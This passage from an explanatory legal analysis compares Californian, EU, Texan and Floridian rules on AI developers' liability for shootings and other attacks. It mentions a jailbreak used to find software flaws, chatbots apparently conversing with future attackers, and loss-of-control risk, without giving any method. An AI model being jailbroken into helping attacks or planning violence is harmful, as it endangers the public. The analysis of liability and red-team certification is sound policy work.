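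The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and a company that ignores it owes no fine. A company's public promise to follow the accord could still matter, because American regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers about their products.

### Deaths below the threshold

A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge falls outside most of these duties. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight.

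The gunman at Florida State University killed two people and the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight, too few to meet the definition. Attacks with many more victims can also fall outside it. In 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas killed about 60 people and wounded hundreds. Even if a chatbot had helped him plan that attack, the definition would have excluded it, because guns aren't on the list of weapons and a human did the shooting. Conventional bombs aren't on the list either, so the law would not have covered most of what former Boko Haram members described.

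California's definition would not clearly have covered the Fable jailbreak. If a person uses a model to find software flaws and then carries out the attack, the model hasn't acted without human oversight. The definition also excludes the risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, which reflects the objection that a search engine could provide the same information.

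The EU's definition of systemic risk covers harm that can spread on a large scale, with no minimum number of deaths. The code of practice names four risks that developers must always consider: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Shootings don't fit easily under any of them. The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes the death of one person. A developer might therefore have to report a fatal shooting that its model contributed to, even if it had no clear duty to guard against it.

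It makes sense to regulate catastrophic risks in advance, because a company may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a biological attack, and no court can undo one. Courts are better able to deal with a shooting after it happens. But the harm from smaller attacks adds up, even if no single attack comes near California's threshold.

Legislatures could cover these cases without treating each one as a catastrophe, for example by requiring large chatbot services to monitor for planned violence.

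### Rules that change who pays

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so OpenAI's argument in the American cases that ChatGPT isn't a product would fail in the EU. Victims can bring a claim over a single death or injury and, as in an American design-defect claim, don't have to prove that the developer was careless.

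Its argument about information might do better. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. Similarly, the EU's highest court held in *Krone* (2021) that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. European victims will probably have to argue, as in Florida, that the fault lay in the chatbot's design and not just in a fact it provided.

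They will have some advantages over American plaintiffs. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If a defect in the product contributed to the harm, the developer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the attacker.

The directive lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence will seldom help with jailbreaks, because developers publicly say that their models can be jailbroken. They would do better to argue that people aren't entitled to expect perfect resistance from any model, and that theirs was as safe as the public could reasonably expect.

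Breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. But a developer that complies with the AI Act can still be held liable, because compliance doesn't prove that its product was safe. Similarly, American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of care, not as a complete defence.

Some American laws give developers more protection. Florida law presumes that a product isn't defective if it met government standards that were a condition of selling it and were designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. This presumption would be little help to OpenAI in the Florida State University cases even if California's SB 53 had been in force at the time, because SB 53 doesn't make compliance a condition of sale and its standards aren't designed to prevent shootings.

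A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage violence or crime. It gives companies a defence if they find a violation through their own red teaming or largely follow a federal guide to managing AI risks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence doesn't apply to a lawsuit by a victim's family.

An early draft of California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Such a defence could encourage companies to invest in safeguards, because they would know in advance what a court would accept. But certifiers would be tempted to be lenient, since developers would choose and pay them, and victims would have to prove that a certified model was unsafe.

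A defence of this kind makes sense only if the certifier runs its own attacks on the model, repeats the tests when the model changes, and loses its approval if it certifies models that others easily break. The defence should also cover only the risks the certifier tested. For example, a developer whose model has strongly resisted questions about nerve agents has earned some protection if someone finds a new way to get such an answer, but not in a case about the model's months of conversation with a future gunman.
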